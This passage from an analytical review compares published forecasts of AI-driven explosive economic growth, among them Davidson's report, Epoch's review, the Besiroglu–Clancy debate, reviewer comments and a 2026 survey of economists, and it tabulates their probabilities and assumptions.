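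The review gives two estimates of its own but argues only for the first, which is conditional. It concludes that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AI automates nearly all work, and an appendix defines that phrase as 33% to 66%. The introduction also gives an unconditional forecast, with about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen. The two estimates are compatible. For example, if there were an 80% chance of such AI and a 65% chance that explosive growth would follow, the combined probability would be 52%.

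Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate the probability of a different event, a single year in which GWP rises 30% above its previous peak. Davidson's 60% is for more than ten years of growth that fast in GWP per person. Erdil and Besiroglu gave a similar or lower probability to a less demanding event, so they are a little more cautious than Davidson about what happens after AI arrives.

### How Epoch's review rated the arguments

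Of their three arguments for explosive growth, Erdil and Besiroglu relied most on increasing returns, as Davidson did. They were more cautious about a calculation in which technology stands still and the economy grows only by building more AI workers and other capital. In that case, growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI worker is below

$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that people reinvest. The review estimates the cost at $15,000, assuming that an AI worker needs about as much computation as a human brain. People would then have to reinvest at least 20% of output, or about 40% if machines wore out at 30% a year. If the brain uses ten times as much computation, as some estimates suggest, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to reinvest everything. Cheaper hardware could make up for that in about eight years, if prices keep halving every two and a half years.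 The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

Erdil and Besiroglu were least confident in the argument from a one-time jump in output. If machines can do nine-tenths of tasks in almost unlimited quantities, all workers move to the remaining tenth, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. Growth would average 30% a year only if this happened within about 18 years, and they conceded that it might take much longer.

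They also rated nine objections by how likely each was to prevent explosive growth. "Unlikely" means 10% to 33%, and "very unlikely" means 1% to 10%.

| Objection | Rating in Epoch's review | Davidson's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | Shares the 25% for bottlenecks |
| Land, energy and other inputs that are hard to expand | Unlikely | Shares the 25% for bottlenecks |
| Slow automation | Unlikely | Partially convincing |
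| AI that doesn't reliably do what people want | Unlikely | No separate objection |
| Official statistics that miss the growth | Unlikely | No separate objection |
| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | Unconvincing, or partially convincing in Appendix A |
| A preference for human workers | Very unlikely | No clear place in the calculation |
| Earlier technologies did not speed growth up | Very unlikely | Partially convincing |
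| Physical limits | Very unlikely | Partially convincing for limits on an essential task |

The largest difference concerns regulation and scarce inputs. Davidson gave his seven bottlenecks together a 25% chance of preventing explosive growth, whereas *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives regulation alone up to 33%, and inputs that are hard to expand 10% to 33%. If these two objections are independent and each has a probability in the middle of its range, the chance that at least one prevents explosive growth is 38%. This supports a bottleneck estimate closer to 40% than to 25%.

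Erdil and Besiroglu expected AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than nuclear power regulation. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but haven't stopped it, because a country gains so much by having them. The comparison, like the example of England's export bans, fits rivalry between countries better than the rules a country sets for itself.

They were less worried than Davidson about the objection based on the record of earlier technologies. They argued that electricity and computers did not let investment increase the supply of labor, so their effect on growth is a poor guide to the effect of AI that does let it. Davidson accepted the same explanation but still called the objection partially convincing.

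Their treatment of slow automation shows why the definition of the event matters. They thought the transition from AI with a noticeable economic effect to AI that does everything might take 30 to 40 years at most. Even a slower transition could end in very fast growth, because the tasks not yet automated limit output until machines take them over too. Suppose machines take over one percentage point of tasks each year and do each one 100 times as productively as people, with an elasticity of 0.5. Output only doubles in the first 50 years, but it rises about 11-fold in the last ten. Growth is above 30% only in the final three years, which meets Erdil and Besiroglu's definition but not Appendix G's.

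The overall verdict depends heavily on how much the objections overlap. If all nine were independent, each with a probability in the middle of its range, the chance that none prevented explosive growth would be

0.785⁵ × 0.945⁴ = 24%.

If the objections overlapped completely, the chance of explosive growth would be 78.5%. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the overlap was large, so they put the chance at about even. They called any conditional probability below 20% unreasonably low. That seems too strong, since their own ratings imply little more than 20% if the objections are independent.

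### Besiroglu and Clancy

*The Great Inflection* (2023) is a debate on the question in the magazine *Asterisk* between Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, an innovation economist who was then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy. They defined explosive growth as growth of at least ten times the past century's average rate for at least a decade. Assuming AI that can do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the probability at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

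Clancy took the definition to mean 20% a year per person, since income per person in the United States grew by about 2% a year in the 20th century. Ten years of growth at 20% would multiply income by about six, while ten years at 30% would multiply it by almost 14. He also put most of his probability near the low end of explosive growth, so his probability that growth reaches Davidson's 30% threshold must be lower than 10% to 20%.

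Besiroglu's conditional probability of 65% is close to Davidson's 60%. They differ more on the chance of getting the AI, which Besiroglu put at about 80% this century and Davidson at 45% by 2080. Multiplying Besiroglu's two figures gives an unconditional probability of 52%. But he ended the debate by calling any conditional probability between 25% and 75% reasonable.

Clancy disagreed with Davidson at two later steps. Davidson put 80% on a tendency toward explosive growth, but Clancy doubted that growth models could make strong predictions so far outside historical experience. Clancy also expected "a billion little bottlenecks", where Davidson put 75% on there being no bottleneck. Lowering both probabilities to 40% would give 16%, in the middle of Clancy's range.

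His bottlenecks differ from Davidson's in that he didn't think any one of them could prevent explosive growth. Crops need a season to grow, for example, and a robot learning a trade may get new data no faster than a human apprentice does. Rival advertisers or political parties could use AI against each other without adding anything to output. Some industries might avoid these obstacles and grow explosively, but, like farming, they would then make up little of GDP. Davidson mostly asked whether any single limit was strong enough to prevent explosive growth, and that approach can miss this kind of slowdown.

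Besiroglu replied that a large share of tasks, perhaps a quarter or more, would have to resist automation, and that investors would concentrate on those tasks. Clancy answered that investors have always had this incentive, yet growth has stayed at about 2%.

That is a fair reply for partial automation, but it is weaker if AI does almost everything. Some of Clancy's examples, such as licensing rules and a lack of robots, are reasons AI might not do a job it is capable of doing. Besiroglu gave his 65% for an economy in which AI has already automated the vast majority of tasks, so those obstacles would mostly be gone. The two may therefore disagree less than their numbers suggest.

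Clancy also linked his doubts about forecasting to his doubts about AI. He argued that if pure reasoning were powerful enough to predict an economy transformed by a new technology, a technology with vastly more intelligence could probably remake the world. He suspected that pure reasoning was not that powerful.

### What reviewers of the draft thought

Benjamin Jones, the economist who praised the report's balance, declined to give a number but thought 30% growth by 2100 "very unlikely". He objected to Davidson's argument that growth has risen tenfold before and might do so again. That ratio depends on ancient growth rates that nobody knows well. If growth rose from 0.03% to 3%, it rose 100-fold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. Jones argued that history is more reliable as evidence that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

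Davidson accepted that the ratio is sensitive and said he was less inclined to rely on it. He still thought the tenfold argument was a good answer to anyone who dismissed 30% growth without considering it. Jones, however, had considered such growth and found it improbable.

Davidson also suggested a route that would need few new inventions. If AI let everyone consume as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, average income would rise about 100-fold, which would take 18 years at 30% annual growth. Jones replied that this was a different argument, about poor countries and poor people catching up. AI would have to overcome corruption, conflict and weak property rights, which growth models of AI leave out.

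Jones and Davidson disagreed less about how long explosive growth might last. Jones found a limited period, such as a decade, more plausible than sustained growth at 30%, and Davidson agreed that longer periods were less likely. Since Appendix G requires only a little more than ten years, part of Jones's skepticism was about a more extreme event than Davidson was forecasting.

Another reviewer found Davidson's assessment reasonable and mainly questioned how long such growth could continue. At 30% growth a year, the average person's income would reach $4 billion in about 46 years, and the reviewer wondered why anyone would want more. Korinek called the report's answers "necessarily tentative, speculative and uncertain", given the questions it addressed.

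### Economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress

The 2018 survey of economists did not mention AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked about it directly, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, and 38 superforecasters. Respondents predicted American GDP growth overall and under three scenarios for AI progress by 2030.

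In the rapid scenario, AI does most cognitive and physical work better than people and just as cheaply and reliably, and robots can help in any home or factory. That standard is at least as demanding as Davidson's virtual worker. Economists gave the scenario an average probability of 14%.

| Group | Expected growth in 2045–2049, all scenarios | Expected growth if AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
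|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

These are growth rates, so they don't directly give a probability of explosive growth. But Karger and colleagues also combined the economists' individual forecasts into one distribution, and its 90th percentile for the rapid scenario was 8.43%. The economists as a group therefore put the chance of growth averaging 30% over those five years below 10% in that scenario.

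According to Davidson, if AI that arrived by 2030 was ever going to bring explosive growth, it should do so by about 2050. His 60% is therefore far higher than the economists' figure of less than 10%, although the comparison is imperfect. The survey would miss an explosion that ended before 2045 or began after 2049. Respondents were also told that regulation and social norms might delay the use of AI, but Davidson's 60% allows for such obstacles too.

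The forecasts also differ in whether they account for disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that some economists considered war, social collapse and existential risks from AI. Davidson's probabilities assume that civilization does not collapse. This difference could explain some of the very low growth forecasts, but not why the high ones are so far below 30%.

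The economists' other reasons were slow adoption by businesses, slow construction of power plants and data centers, and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy. Respondents with the highest forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

The survey has a selection problem, since only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted finished it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting for experience and region made little difference to the results, but it can't correct for a greater interest in AI among people willing to spend about eight hours on the questions. If that interest made them more optimistic than other economists, the gap between Davidson and the profession as a whole would be even larger.

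### The forecasts side by side

Davidson seems not to have published a new probability since 2021. His later work still supports the report's mechanism for explosive growth. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* describes him as expecting human-level AI to put billions of virtual researchers to work. His 2026 simulation with co-authors gives no probability that its assumptions hold, so it is not a revised forecast.

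| Source | Event | Date | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, Appendix G | Over 30% a year per person for more than ten years | Begins before 2100 | None | About 30% |
| Davidson, Appendix G | Same | Begins before 2100 | Capable AI by 2080 | 60% |
| *Explosive growth from AI automation*, conclusion | GWP 30% above its previous peak in one year | This century | Human-level AI this century | 33–66% |
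| *Explosive growth from AI automation*, introduction | Widespread automation, then the same growth | This century | None | About even |
| Besiroglu, in Clancy and Besiroglu | Ten times the past century's growth for a decade | None stated | AI automates most or all tasks | 65% |
| Clancy, in Clancy and Besiroglu | Same | None stated | Same | 10–20% |
| Benjamin Jones | Growth of 30% a year | By 2100 | None | "Very unlikely" |
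| Economists, in Karger and colleagues | Average American GDP growth of 30% or more | 2045–2049 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Below 10% |

The last row is an inference from the combined distribution, because the survey did not ask about 30% growth.

Davidson's 60% is near the top of the conditional forecasts. Stricter definitions can't explain all the lower estimates, since Clancy's threshold was 20% and Davidson's was 30%. Each of these forecasts assumes that very capable AI arrives, so the disagreement is about what it would do to the economy.

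### How much the agreement is worth

Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu reached similar conditional probabilities, but not independently. Erdil and Besiroglu thanked Davidson for feedback on their review, which Open Philanthropy supported. Besiroglu recommended Davidson's blog post in *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He also based his estimate of an 80% chance of capable AI partly on work by Davidson and Cotra. Because he took part in both the review and the debate, the two shouldn't count as separate judgments.

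All three also rely on the same family of growth models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls both Davidson's report and Epoch's review useful as thought experiments but limited in their methods. Anyone who accepts that criticism should give both less weight and can't use one to defend the other.

The skeptics were also familiar with these arguments. In Coefficient Giving's copy of his blog post, Davidson thanks ten people for comments or reviews, including Benjamin Jones, Charles Jones, Korinek and Trammell. Clancy worked at Open Philanthropy, which published the report. The survey is more independent because its numbers come from the respondents, though Open Philanthropy funded it and Trammell co-wrote it.

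Economists can take Davidson's arguments seriously and still reach a much lower probability than his 60%. Benjamin Jones read Davidson's case closely and discussed it with him, yet still found 30% growth very unlikely. Clancy agreed that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can produce ideas, but still gave a probability of 10% to 20%.

Karger and colleagues also found, in a larger sample, that experts disagreed about long-run growth mostly because they held different views of AI's economic effects, rather than of how fast AI would progress. The sources in Davidson's calculation differ most over whether capable AI will arrive. But replacing his 60% with 15%, the middle of Clancy's range, lowers the total from 28% to 8%, and replacing his 45% with Besiroglu's 80% raises it to 48%.
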